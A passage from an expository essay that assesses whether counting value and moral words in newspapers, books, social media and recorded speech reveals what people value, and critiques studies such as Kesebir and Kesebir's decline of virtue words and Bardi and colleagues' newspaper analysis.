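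The counts described the group better. In all three studies, benevolence ranked first in both the texts and the ratings. Across the ten values, the average text scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.62, 0.57 and 0.52. The biggest discrepancy was achievement, which was always among the top three values in the texts but never in the ratings. This may be because of what the students wrote about, since a story about a great challenge usually involves effort and success, whatever the writer values most. The size of the word lists may also have affected the results, since the dictionary has 140 words for self-direction and only 85 for security.

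The text scores did not reproduce Schwartz's circle either. Power and achievement should be neighbours, but in the first study they were almost at opposite ends of one dimension, and security was close to hedonism. In the second study, power was near benevolence, which should be on the other side of the circle. The three maps scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on a measure of overall similarity, but their separate dimensions matched the theory much less well, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.71.

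Fischer and colleagues suggest that stories describe particular situations, and that the values people express in a situation may be structured differently from the values they hold in general. Someone can pursue achievement at work and benevolence at home on the same day, and a life story will mention both. They also question whether self-reports are the right standard, because writing is a form of behaviour and lacks some of the known biases of questionnaires. This objection is reasonable, but if the counts don't need to match what people say about their values, they should predict something else, such as what people do.

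### A century of newspapers

Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008), in *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, counted value words in American newspapers from 1900 to 2000. They chose three nouns for each of Schwartz's ten values, such as "luxury", "pleasure" and "delight" for hedonism and "power", "strength" and "control" for power. For each year, they counted the pages that contained all three nouns for a value and divided by the number of pages that contained "the", which was effectively every page in English.

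Requiring three words to appear on the same page reduces the problem of double meanings. "Respect" can refer to many things, but it is more likely to concern tradition on a page that also contains "custom" and "tradition". However, the three words can come from unrelated articles on that page. Pages with more text are also more likely to contain all three, and dividing by the number of pages doesn't correct for that.

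The researchers first checked whether the ten values were related to one another in the newspapers as they are in surveys. They calculated the correlations between the values across the years and compared them with those from a survey of 545 American students. The two sets matched at 0.93, which looks like strong support for the method.

But they describe the comparison as covering 55 correlations, and ten values form only 45 pairs. The other ten appear to be the correlations of each value with itself, which are perfect in any data. Including them raises the match a great deal. If the 45 real correlations averaged zero in both sets, had a standard deviation of 0.3, and were unrelated between the newspapers and the survey, adding ten perfect correlations to each set would still produce an overall match of about 0.67. The 0.93 match is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

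Bardi and colleagues then chose one behaviour to represent each value and compared the word counts with national statistics. For example, they used patents per person for achievement, alcohol consumption for hedonism, voter turnout for self-direction and the share of workers employed as police or guards for security. The average correlation between a value's words and its own behaviour was 0.56, compared with 0.07 for mismatched pairs. After they controlled for the year, the average relationship was 0.33 for matching pairs and 0.02 for mismatched ones.

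The average correlations support the method, but many of the individual results are odd. Words for power correlated at only 0.33 with the share of the population in the military, the measure chosen for that value. They correlated at 0.79 with donations to the charity United Way, the behaviour chosen for universalism, while universalism words correlated with those donations at only 0.47. Words for tradition had almost no correlation with the number of churches (0.09). The average for mismatched pairs is near zero partly because large positive and negative correlations cancel out.

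Figures that rise or fall over a century often correlate even when they are unrelated. Controlling for the year removes a steady trend, but not slower waves such as depressions and wars. Neighbouring years also resemble each other, so 101 years provide far fewer than 101 independent observations. Bardi and colleagues considered a statistical method designed for such data but decided against it, because they thought the fluctuations might be meaningful and because the behavioural records had gaps.

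Newspapers also report and advertise the behaviours themselves. The strongest match was a correlation of 0.89 between words for stimulation ("excitement", "novelty" and "thrill") and the number of films released. A page of cinema advertisements could easily contain all three words, and more films would mean more advertisements. Security words rose sharply at the beginning of the Second World War. Americans may well have come to value security more then, but newspapers would have printed those words more often anyway to cover the war.

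### Uses the evidence supports

The best-supported use of moral word counts is to find texts for people to read. Someone who wants to study how parties argue about fairness can use a dictionary to search nearly a million sentences and then judge the results by hand. An occasional false match, such as a sentence about fair weather, takes a few seconds to discard. Stecker and Hopp recommend tools that tend to give high scores, such as DDR, for this kind of search, because missing relevant passages is worse than collecting some irrelevant ones.

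Counts can also help compare groups of texts, as long as the texts are of the same kind and the researcher is asking what they discuss. The result is more credible if it holds across several tools and in a hand-coded sample of the texts. Stecker and Hopp call for software that would score a text with all the available tools at once, which would make it harder to report only results from the dictionary that gave the expected answer. Translated word lists need a separate check in each language.

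The evidence doesn't support using word counts to judge what a particular person values. An employer who ranked applicants by the benevolence words in their personal statements would do little better than chance, and applicants could easily learn which words to add. More advanced language processing does better for some moral concerns, especially purity, but it would still often rank two people in the wrong order.

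Word counts can show that values changed over time only with support from a source that doesn't depend on the same texts. A historian who finds more security words in the newspapers of 1940 can conclude that the papers wrote more about security. To show that readers had come to value security more, the historian would need something like opinion polls from the same years, or evidence that people gave up other things they wanted in order to be safer.

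## Why frequent mention and importance come apart

Before a word such as "honest" turns up in a corpus, something has to make honesty relevant, somebody has to remark on it, and that person has to choose "honest" over "truthful" or "straight". Somebody also has to collect the remark. For one group of speakers, the first three steps multiply:

uses per million words = occasions per million words × P(mention | occasion) × P(word | mention)

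An occasion is any moment when the value bears on what people are doing or discussing. P(mention | occasion) is the chance that someone then refers to the value in any words, and P(word | mention) is the chance that they use the word the researcher is counting. Most corpora mix several groups of speakers, so a word's overall frequency is the average of its frequency in each group, weighted by how much text the group supplies. How much people care about a value can affect any of these quantities, but so can many other things.

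Suppose nearly all the staff of a shop value honesty more than punctuality, and would rather work with an honest colleague who is often late than with a punctual thief. But shifts start every day, whereas money rarely goes missing from the till. The staff also take one another's honesty for granted and seldom mention it, but they complain half the time when someone is late. The managers' emails are full of reminders to be punctual.

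| | Honesty | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions per million words of staff talk | 100 | 400 |
| Chance of a mention on each occasion | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mentions per million words, in any wording | 10 | 200 |
| Chance that a mention uses "honest" or "punctual" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Uses of the word per million words of staff talk | 5 | 20 |
| Uses of the word per million words of managers' emails | 5 | 80 |
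| Uses per million words in a corpus drawn equally from both | 5 | 50 |

"Punctual" is ten times as frequent as "honest" in this corpus, although the staff care more about honesty. Counting synonyms would not help, because the staff usually say "late" or "on time" instead of "punctual". They use "punctual" four times as often as "honest", but they mention punctuality 20 times as often as honesty. Dividing by the number of occasions removes part of the distortion, but the results, 0.5 for punctuality and 0.1 for honesty, still rank punctuality higher.

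Tracking a single word over time avoids some of these problems but not all. If someone steals from a shop's till, honesty might be relevant to more of the staff's conversations for a few months, and they might mention it in a larger share of those conversations. Their use of "honest" could rise from 5 to 60 per million words, a twelvefold increase, even if they valued honesty exactly as much as before.

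Researchers can estimate some of these quantities. Time-use diaries show how often people are in a given kind of situation. A researcher who knows whose speech is in a corpus can reweight it, although this is difficult for books because the mix of books changes from decade to decade. The chance of a mention is the hardest to estimate because a corpus contains no record of the occasions when people could have mentioned something but didn't.

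### How much everyday talk is about morality

The study that found moral language in only 2.2 per cent of Facebook posts also covered conversation. The researchers first asked 581 Americans how much of their daily talk touched on morality. They put the question in four ways, and the average answer was 21.5 per cent.

They then used recordings from 542 other Americans, who had carried a device that captured short stretches of sound at intervals during the day. At least three trained assistants read each of the 50,961 transcripts. They found content related to one of the moral foundations in 3.9 per cent and more general moral talk, with words like "right" and "wrong", in another 0.8 per cent, for a total of 4.7 per cent. For Facebook, the researchers trained a classifier on 6,983 posts that people had labelled and applied it to 111,886 posts.

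Ranking Americans' moral concerns by frequency would give a different order in the Facebook posts than in the recordings. In the posts, fairness made up 47.5 per cent of the moral content and care 31.4 per cent. In the recordings, care came first, and even purity came up more often than fairness. Neither sample was typical of the country. The Facebook users had signed up through a website about morality. The people recorded were breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated, older adults, and people who wore the recorder before and after a meditation course. The researchers attributed the high figure for purity mainly to the meditation group.

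The researchers suggest that people overestimate how often they discuss morality because a few memorable conversations come easily to mind, because they count things they only thought of saying, and because they want to look good. People may also overestimate how often they discuss every topic. In one version of the survey, participants gave separate percentages for 15 topics. The averages ranged from 8 per cent for fashion to 22.7 per cent for food, so they must add up to more than 100 per cent. One conversation can cover several topics, but the total still suggests that participants overestimated.

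Part of the gap could also come from the units. Participants estimated a share of conversations, while the assistants coded short snippets, and a conversation is usually longer than a snippet. If each snippet has a 4.7 per cent chance of containing moral content, independently of the others, then

chance that a conversation of *n* snippets contains some = 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*n*

With *n* = 5, the result is 21 per cent, almost exactly what people estimated. Moral remarks tend to cluster, so a real conversation would have to be longer than five snippets to reach that figure. Even so, the comparison does not show that people's estimates are five times too high.

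The researchers take seriously the possibility that morality matters less in daily life than most people suppose. If so, they argue, philosophers and religious thinkers who hold that moral considerations override all others need to explain why people don't seem to give them that weight. But the researchers point out that people don't voice all their moral thoughts, and that morality may work by limiting what people consider doing. For example, a nurse who would never consider stealing a patient's ring has no reason to tell her colleagues so.

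The recordings fit both interpretations, because they don't show how many moral choices people made in silence. Other research suggests that morality matters to people even when they don't discuss it. For instance, people give great weight to moral character when they form an impression of someone. So although the low percentages are good evidence that Americans seldom talk about morality, they are weak evidence of how much Americans care about it. A better test would be to see what people give up, such as money or a friendship, to do the right thing.

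### Values that everyone shares

Paul Grice's maxim of quantity is that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs, and no more. Since listeners already know what is normal, speakers tend to leave it out. This causes reporting bias, a gap between how often something occurs or matters and how often people mention it.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared how often events are mentioned in about a trillion words of web text with how often they happen. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times, though hugs are far more common than murders. American accident figures for 2006 included 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. There were about 2.7 mentions for each motorcycle crash and 7,300 for each plane crash. These rates are rough because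 the web pages also discuss crashes from other years, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of that size.

Their explanation includes the best argument for counting value words. They propose that people are more likely to report things they value, even when the news is unsurprising. An account of a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but probably not the number of chipmunks killed. They also propose that the more expected something is, the less likely people are to report it. A widely shared value that people nearly always live up to is both important and expected, so the two tendencies work against each other, and we can't tell from a count alone which was stronger.

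Researchers have measured how often people help each other in everyday life without being thanked. In *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018) filmed daily life in homes and villages and collected requests, such as asking for the salt, in eight languages from five continents. The other person clearly agreed or refused in 1,057 cases, and did what was asked in 928 of them (88 per cent). The person who had asked expressed appreciation in only 51 of those 928 cases (5.5 per cent), counting "sweet" or a nod as well as "thank you". The rate was 14.5 per cent in English and zero, out of 96 cases, in Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador with no conventional way of saying "thank you".

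People in all eight communities usually helped when asked, so the rarity of thanks among Cha'palaa speakers doesn't show that they care little about helping one another. Floyd and colleagues suggest that nobody needs to comment when someone does their part, because people share an understanding of what they owe one another. Most of the requests were small and came from family, friends or neighbours, and thanks may be more common between strangers or after a large favour.

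Researchers can correct this distortion where they can observe behaviour. Floyd and colleagues counted requests as well as thanks, so they could measure directly how likely people were to express thanks. They also measured cooperation by how often people complied with requests, which didn't depend on words. Where only text is available, Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for sentences that reveal what a speaker takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. The same approach could work for values. "He didn't even apologise" shows that the speaker expected an apology and thinks less of the man for not giving one. However, "He's a salesman, but he's honest" shows only that the speaker expects salesmen to lie, so a researcher would have to separate what people expect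 from what they approve of.

Language models learn from text with the same gaps. According to *The World of an Octopus* (2021), writers are less likely to mention an object's colour when the object has only one typical colour, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "green banana" is a more likely phrase than "yellow banana".

### Values under threat or in dispute

People start to mention a value they had taken for granted when someone violates it. In the web text, "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time", though people are very unlikely to be late 15 times as often as they are on time. A threat to a value gives people more occasions to mention it and makes them more likely to mention it on each occasion. The theft did this in the shop, and the outbreak of the Second World War probably did it for security in American newspapers.

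Disagreement about a value can also make people mention it less, at least in private. For *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), researchers at Yale and George Mason University interviewed 1,068 American adults in April 2026. Global warming was at least somewhat important personally to 65 per cent of them, but 69 per cent said they rarely or never discussed it with family and friends. Only 17 per cent heard people they knew talk about it at least once a month, down from a peak of 25 per cent a few years earlier. Some may want to avoid an argument, and others may have nothing new to say.

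A corpus of family conversations would therefore contain little about an issue that most Americans say matters to them. A survey can correct for this because everyone answers the same question, including people who never raise the subject. But it is easy to tell an interviewer that something is important, and only 35 per cent called global warming very or extremely important. Spending is a stricter test, and in the same survey 29 per cent said that, at least once in the past year, they had bought a company's products to reward it for taking steps against global warming. Those answers rely on memory and goodwill, so sales records would be better evidence.

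When people mention a threatened value more often, researchers can usefully check whether those people also sacrifice more for it, for instance by accepting higher taxes or longer queues for security.

### Subjects people avoid

Some concerns are important but uncomfortable to discuss. The Conversation Project's *New Survey Reveals 'Conversation Disconnect'* reports that more than nine in ten Americans consider it important to discuss what care they and the people close to them would want when dying, but fewer than three in ten have done so.

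A taboo about death seems to explain only part of this silence. Medical Xpress (2021) reported a later poll that asked older adults who had not had the conversation why. Only 23 per cent said they didn't like talking about such things, while 56 per cent said they hadn't got around to it. Some of the second group may have been putting off a subject they dreaded, but the poll suggests that many people were waiting for an occasion. Among those who had completed a legal form about their wishes, 15 per cent said a hospital stay, an operation or a worry about their health had prompted them.

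Surveys can correct for taboos only if people are willing to answer the questions. In *Exploring domains and ways of expressing gratitude in older couples*, few participants said they were grateful for physical affection or sex, although intimacy is important in close relationships. The researchers suspect that people of that generation avoid the subject, perhaps especially with an interviewer in the room. An anonymous questionnaire might get different answers. People's private behavior, such as how they spend their time together or what they write in a will, is also informative.

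People may avoid moral language at work without being ashamed of anything. In *The moral muteness of managers* (1989), Bird and Waters coined the title phrase for managers who act for moral reasons but cite practicality and the company's interests. A manager who thinks it wrong to pollute a river may tell the board that cleaning it up will reduce the risk of a fine. In terms of the formula, she has an occasion to mention a moral value and acts on that value, but she uses business words.

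To find out whether this habit is confined to Britain and America, the study compared interviews from 2002 to 2004 with 14 British and 17 German managers in food retail and energy, who answered the same questions about the environment. The British managers stressed that they were morally neutral, while the Germans tended to use moral arguments and often gave them more weight than financial ones. With so few interviews, and only one manager from most of the companies, this is weak evidence about the two countries as a whole. But it does show that the convention can vary from one business culture to another, so counting moral words in company documents could make German firms look more principled than British firms that behave the same way.

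To correct for this, a researcher would have to look at decisions. A company that turns down a profitable but harmful contract reveals something about its managers' priorities, even if the minutes record only "reputational risk". One decision is rarely conclusive, because that risk may have been the real reason. The best evidence comes from cases where the moral choice clearly cost the company money and outsiders were unlikely to find out.

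### Moral words as a means of persuasion

Politicians have the opposite incentive, since moral language can win attention and mobilise supporters. In questionnaires, conservatives consistently rate loyalty, authority and purity as more relevant to morality than liberals do. But Wang and Inbar found in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* that, in tweets from January 2016 to January 2018, Democrats in Congress used more moral language than Republicans for all five moral foundations, including those three.

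These ten results, one for the virtues and one for the vices of each foundation, may be closer to one result, because the vector method hardly distinguished the foundations when other researchers applied it to party manifestos. The difference was also specific to its time or medium. In speeches to Congress from 1981 to 2017, Democrats used more moral language in only two of the ten categories, the virtues of care and fairness.

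Holding power made a more consistent difference. In both the House and the Senate, the minority party used more moral language in most categories, whether it was Democratic or Republican. The clearest exception was the virtue side of authority, which the researchers measured with the words "authority", "obey", "respect" and "tradition". The majority used more of this language in both chambers. Politicians have more reason to praise respect for authority when they hold it.

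Losing the presidency had much less effect on moral language in the speeches, where any difference was at most 0.07 standard deviations. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, moral language in Democrats' tweets rose by 0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations, depending on the category. Wang and Inbar suggest that the effect may have been larger in the tweets because Trump was unusually polarising, because his victory was a surprise, or because politicians behave differently on Twitter.

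They also suggest why a party out of power would moralise more. Its members may feel that their group is under threat and defend it by treating its values as sacred, or they may be trying to mobilise voters to win back a majority. The words can be sincere in either case, since a senator can believe everything in a speech about injustice and still give it because an election is coming.

Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing a party's periods in opposition with each other, and its periods in office with each other. If a party uses more fairness language in its latest period in opposition than it did in earlier ones, being out of power can't explain the difference. Researchers can also use votes and budgets to check whether a party that talked about fairness to poor families in opposition funds the programmes it demanded once it is in office, when doing so means giving up something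 else its supporters want.

### The lean towards positive words

People also use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones. *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer, 2011) used established lists of 1,034 English, 2,902 German and 1,034 Spanish words that people had rated for pleasantness. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rating in each list was close to neutral. Weighting each word by how often it appeared on the web raised the average to 0.31 in English, 0.20 in German and 0.24 in Spanish.

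Pleasant words do tend to be used more often, but pleasantness leaves most of the variation in frequency unexplained. The correlation between the two was between 0.14 and 0.24, similar to the figures for trait words. "Party" and "sunrise" had the same pleasantness rating, but "party" appeared 145 times per million words and "sunrise" seven times. That difference doesn't show that people like parties 20 times as much as sunrises.

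Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, started instead from the most common words, about 10,000 in each of ten languages. They collected 50 ratings of each word from native speakers on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. In all 24 of their corpora, the median word scored above 5. But within these lists, the more common words were hardly more positive than the less common ones, with the average rating falling by only about 0.1 points over 10,000 places in the frequency ranking.

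Garcia and colleagues objected that asking people how happy a word makes them invites cheerful answers. In *Reply to Garcia et al* (2015), Dodds, Clark and colleagues replied that their raters had scored "the" at 4.98, so the survey had not simply pushed every rating upwards. They also accused their critics of using a list that lacked many rarer words to measure the effect of frequency.

Although they disagree, their main findings can be reconciled. If common words are mostly positive and the language as a whole is more balanced, positive words will be more frequent across a list that includes many rare words, even if frequency has almost no relation to positivity among the most common ones. Both findings mean that words of praise have a built-in advantage over words of blame in a count of value words.

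Dodds and colleagues go further and suggest that the bias points to "a positive social evolution", possibly linked to the growth of human rights and the decline of violence. The ratings give little support for this, because a word can be pleasant for reasons unrelated to how people treat each other. The highest-scoring grammatical and number words included "billion" (7.56) and "million" (7.38), which both scored above "equality" (7.08).

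Garcia and colleagues found almost no relationship between a word's frequency and how strong a feeling it conveyed when they ignored whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. Strongly charged words were, if anything, slightly rarer than mild ones. Yet in the German studies of trait words, importance depended mainly on how strongly a word praised or condemned. This is a more serious problem for using frequency to measure importance, because frequency tends to follow whether a word is positive rather than how strong it is.

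This is the easiest distortion to correct, because ratings of pleasantness already exist for thousands of words. A researcher can compare "kind" with equally positive words and "cruel" with equally negative ones, and judge a text's tone against the usual positive average rather than a neutral score. But these comparisons don't show whether people care more about encouraging kindness or preventing cruelty. To find out, a researcher would have to make people choose, for example by asking donors to divide a fixed sum between a charity that rewards good neighbours and one that protects children from abuse.

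## Virtue words in a century of books

When moral words become rarer in books, it can look like proof that people care less about morality. In the best-known example, *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined in twentieth century America* (2012), Kesebir and Kesebir tracked how often such words appeared in American books from 1901 to 2000. They used Google Books, a collection of millions of scanned books, mostly from university libraries. Google's Ngram Viewer shows a word's share of all the words in each year's books. The Kesebirs predicted that moral words would become rarer because other research had described the United States as increasingly individualistic.

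The Kesebirs' first study covered ten words for a person's general moral worth: "character", "conscience", "decency", "dignity", "ethics", "morality", "rectitude", "righteousness", "uprightness" and "virtue". Doll (2012) reported that eight of them declined significantly and that six of the ten had already peaked by 1904. The second study covered 50 names of virtues, and 37 of them (74 per cent) declined significantly, including "honesty", "kindness", "courage" and "humility". A few, such as "compassion", "integrity" and "tolerance", became more common. The Kesebirs concluded that moral ideals and virtues had "largely waned from the public conversation".

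They told Doll that it would be a stretch to say Americans had become less moral, although they thought the trend could well lead to "moral confusion". The columnist David Brooks was less careful in a 2013 column, excerpted by The Living Library, where he used the figures in a story of "demoralization". The use of words for courage had fallen by 66 per cent, words for humility by 52 per cent and words for gratitude by 49 per cent. He used the same research in a later essay, which Christianity Today offers to preachers as a sermon illustration under the title *The De-moralization of American Culture*.

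Brooks's story follows from the word counts only if we assume that American writers used these words less, that Americans therefore thought and talked less about virtue, and that they did so because they cared less about it. Each assumption could be wrong even if the counts are correct.

### Different paths for different moral words

Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked 304 moral words and word stems in English-language books from all countries between 1900 and 2007. The terms, which include words for vices, come from the original Moral Foundations Dictionary. They expressed each term's yearly frequency as a percentage of its frequency in its peak year, then averaged the terms in each category, so a rare word counted as much as a common one.

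| Category | Some of its terms | Path from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| General morality | "good", "bad", "evil", "immoral" | Steep fall until about 1980, then an equally steep rise |
| Purity | Words for sanctity and contamination | Much the same as general morality |
| Harm | Words for suffering and care | Gentle fall until about 1960, with rises around the world wars, and a steep rise from about 1980 |
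| Loyalty | "family", "group", "nation", "foreign" | Steady rise |
| Authority | "defy", "dissent", "rebel" | Fall until about 1950, rise to the late 1960s, then another fall |
| Fairness | "unequal", "unfair", "unjust" | Roughly flat until the late 1970s, then a decline |

The Kesebirs correlated each word's frequency with the year, which shows the overall direction of change but can miss a reversal. In the data of Wheeler and colleagues, the frequency of general moral words correlated with the year at −0.92, even though their rebound lasted more than a quarter of the period.

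The fairness result is hard to interpret because the fairness words had no common trend. When Wheeler and colleagues split the words into two random halves, the use of the two halves over time correlated at −0.82, so when one half rose, the other tended to fall.

Some of the other trends probably reflect what books were about, since a book about the protests of the 1960s would probably contain words like "rebel" and "dissent". Wheeler and colleagues speculate that the rebound after 1980 reflects a revival of social conservatism under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher.

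### The changing mix of books

Google Books has, in principle, one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a book that hardly anyone read. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds show in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2015) that a single prolific author can therefore distort word frequencies. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character named Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and in Google's fiction collection, "Lanny" appears much more often than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War.

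Their main concern is that scientific writing made up a growing part of the collection during the twentieth century. The public data don't identify individual books, so they looked for typical signs of scientific writing. "Figure" with a capital letter, as in a chart caption, overtook "figure" in the 1960s. Brackets, "et" and "al" also became more common between the 1950s and the 1980s.

Scientists seldom need words like "mercy" or "humility" in their papers. If science makes up a share *s* of the collection, then

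overall frequency = (1 − *s*) × frequency in general books + *s* × frequency in science

Suppose virtue words always appear 100 times per million words in general books and 10 times per million in science. When science makes up 20 per cent of the collection, the overall frequency is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10, or 82 per million. When science grows to 60 per cent, the overall frequency falls to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10, or 46 per million. Virtue words appear to have declined by 44 per cent, although their frequency within each kind of book has not changed.

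That is close to the 49 per cent fall that Brooks cited for gratitude words, but the changing mix of books may not explain everything. Even if scientists never used a virtue word, raising science's share from 20 to 60 per cent would halve the overall frequency, but courage words fell by 66 per cent. Either science grew by more than in this made-up example, or courage words also became rarer in general books.

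Wheeler and colleagues reply that some kinds of moral language increased, which we wouldn't expect if neutral scientific reports were diluting all of it. This is a fair point about harm words, but it is less convincing for loyalty words because the loyalty list includes "group", which scientists often use in phrases like "control group".

If the growth of science made virtue words less frequent, it should have done the same to many other ordinary words. The linguist Mark Liberman tested this in Language Log's *Lexico-cultural decay?* with ten words that a program chose at random from Dickens's novels. Eight of them, including "narrow", "edges" and "sport", were less frequent in the second half of the century than in the first. "Roof" and "stairway" declined too. "Pew" appeared 16,819 times in the books of 1900 and 27,767 in those of 2000, but the collection grew so much faster that the word's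 share fell by more than half. Scanning errors and strings of digits also count as words, so they may have lowered the share of real words further.

If 80 per cent of ordinary words declined, the likelihood ratio for a declining virtue word cannot exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, even if people were certain to mention a virtue less once they stopped caring about it. Ten words are too few to establish the 80 per cent, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. Liberman also counted any decline, while the Kesebirs counted only significant ones. But without a comparison of this kind, we can't tell whether 74 per cent is a lot.

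The literary scholar Ted Underwood raises the broader problem that nobody knows which genres the collection contains or how their proportions have changed. A decline in "fidelity" could come from a decline in conduct books, which taught readers how to behave, or in biographies that portrayed their subjects as saints. He adds that we could still learn about literary culture from such a change. If publishers stopped printing conduct books because nobody wanted them, that might even be evidence about values, whereas a library buying more chemistry journals would not be.

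### New words and new meanings

Underwood also objects to how the Kesebirs chose their words, which they took from a thesaurus and had people rate online. He argues that people today can't be relied on to know what morality meant in 1900 and may overlook the moral words of their own time. His example is "professional", which is now often a word of praise but is not on the list. If people who once praised a colleague's "diligence" now call her "professional", the count of virtue words will fall even though they admire the same behaviour.

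The 50 words are also all nouns, so the count includes "a man of great honesty" but misses "an honest man". Some declines may just be changes of style. A reader of Language Log's *Ngram morality* suggested this about "ought", which may have become rarer because people say "should" instead.

Words can change their meaning too. *Using the Google Books Ngram Corpus to Study Social Evolution* (Solovyev, 2024) describes research which found that Americans mostly understood happiness as good fortune until the 1920s and later as a state of mind. The Kesebirs suggested that "reliability" became more common because it had become a statistical term, and "ethics" because of the study of philosophy. The words that became less common should get the same scrutiny. "Temperance", for instance, was the name of a campaign against alcohol, and writers had less reason to mention it after Prohibition ended in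 1933.

### A different answer from the same 50 words

In a reanalysis for Wake Forest University's programme on leadership and character, Prinzing tracked the same 50 words in American books from 1800 to 2022. The words' average frequency fell during the nineteenth century, levelled off around 1920 and began to rise in the 1990s. Prinzing found no significant change between 1900 and 1999, the period in which the Kesebirs had found a decline.

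The two results can both be correct because the Kesebirs counted how many words declined, while Prinzing averaged the words' frequencies. Suppose "love" rises from 200 to 210 uses per million words, and nine rarer virtue words each fall from 1 to 0.5. Nine of the ten words have declined, but their average frequency has risen from 20.9 to 21.45. The Kesebirs' method gives "humbleness" the same weight as "love", while Prinzing's average depends mostly on a few common words. Prinzing also used newer data, so some of the difference may come from the books themselves.

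The recent rise may also be partly due to a changing mix of fiction and non-fiction. Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021) estimate in *The rise and fall of rationality in language* that fiction made up about 5 per cent of Google's English collection until 1975 and about 35 per cent in recent years. If novelists used virtue words 150 times per million words and other writers 60 times, that change alone would raise the overall frequency from 64.5 to 91.5 per million, an increase of 42 per cent. The mix in the American books that Prinzing used may have been different.

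But Scheffer and colleagues also have evidence that writing itself changed. They tracked words connected with belief, intuition and the senses, including "faith" and "wisdom" from the Kesebirs' list. These words declined and then surged in both fiction and nonfiction, although the surge was weaker in nonfiction than in the whole collection. The balance between these words and words about science followed a similar course in the *New York Times*. So the rebound in virtue words may well be partly real, but testing that would require tracking the virtue words themselves.

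Researchers ran that test in a similar dispute. Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, argued that the growth of fiction explained a reported rise in phrases typical of distorted thinking. In *Reply to Schmidt et al* (2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues estimated that the growth of fiction would have made these phrases only 16 per cent more frequent between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they had found. They also subtracted the fiction from the collection, and the trend hardly changed. Researchers could do the same with the 50 virtue words.

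### Did people become less moral?

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) used surveys instead of books and found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining. They collected 177 survey questions put to Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people's morality had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, most participants reported a decline. Americans were no more likely to say this in recent surveys than in old ones. A chart of falling virtue words therefore matches what people already believe, which is a good reason to check it carefully.

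They then examined 107 survey questions about morality at the time, which 4.5 million Americans had answered between 1965 and 2020. Many were about specific behaviour, such as whether a person had recently carried a stranger's shopping or been mugged. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the answers. Rates of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an experimental game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, rose between 1956 and 2017.

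A figure of 0.3 per cent doesn't rule out small changes, because individual answers vary so much. If equal numbers of people answered a yes-or-no question in an early and a late survey, a fall in "yes" answers from 55 to 50 per cent would explain only about 0.25 per cent of the variation in answers. The surveys are good evidence against a collapse in everyday decency, but they could miss a decline of a few percentage points. They also rely on self-reports and don't cover the first two-thirds of the period the Kesebirs studied.

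Between 1965 and 2007, general moral words became much rarer in books and then much more common, while people's reports of how others treated them hardly changed. The frequency of moral words is therefore a poor guide to how people behave. It could still reflect their values, since people may admire humility more without becoming humbler, but we would need other evidence to show this.

### What a sound inference would need

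Suppose a researcher wants to show that Americans valued humility less in 1980 than in 1900. A fall in the frequency of "humility" would support the claim if the researcher also did the following:

1. Keep the mix of texts steady, or count each kind of text separately. Pechenick and colleagues recommend the second version of Google's fiction collection, because the first was full of medical writing. The Corpus of Historical American English, whose compilers try to keep its mix of sources stable, is another option. In that corpus, "God" was slightly more frequent in the last decade of the century than in the first.
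2. Compare "humility" with several hundred randomly chosen words that were about equally common in 1900.
3. Build the word list from texts of each period. Underwood praises a study of nineteenth-century novels whose authors first found which words occurred together in the novels and then traced those groups over time. The list should also include adjectives such as "humble", newer terms such as "down-to-earth", and vices such as "arrogance".
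4. Read a sample of passages from each decade to see what the words meant and whether the writers were praising humility, mocking it or discussing it as historians.
5. Choose the dates before looking at the trend. Twenge, Campbell and Gentile reported that individualistic words such as "unique" and "self" had increased since 1960, which fits a story about the counterculture. Liberman found that the trends they described were stronger between 1900 and 1960.
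6. Find evidence from outside the texts, such as surveys that repeatedly asked parents which qualities they wanted in their children, or records of whether employers and voters chose modest candidates over boastful ones.

The last requirement is hardest to meet for the early twentieth century. Few surveys exist from before the 1930s, so a historian might have to rely on school reports, letters of recommendation and obituaries. These are also texts, but their writers had to decide what to praise in a particular person, so a fall in praise for humility in them would be better evidence about values than the same fall across all books.

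## Words for values in different languages

Comparing languages can provide evidence about people in general, whereas a century of American books can show only how one community of writers changed. If peoples who never had contact all have a word for stinginess, they can't have borrowed it from one another, so the cause is probably something that human lives have in common. People have also drawn conclusions about values from differences in how many words languages have for a subject, what their closest equivalents mean and which words they lack.

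### Concepts that recur everywhere

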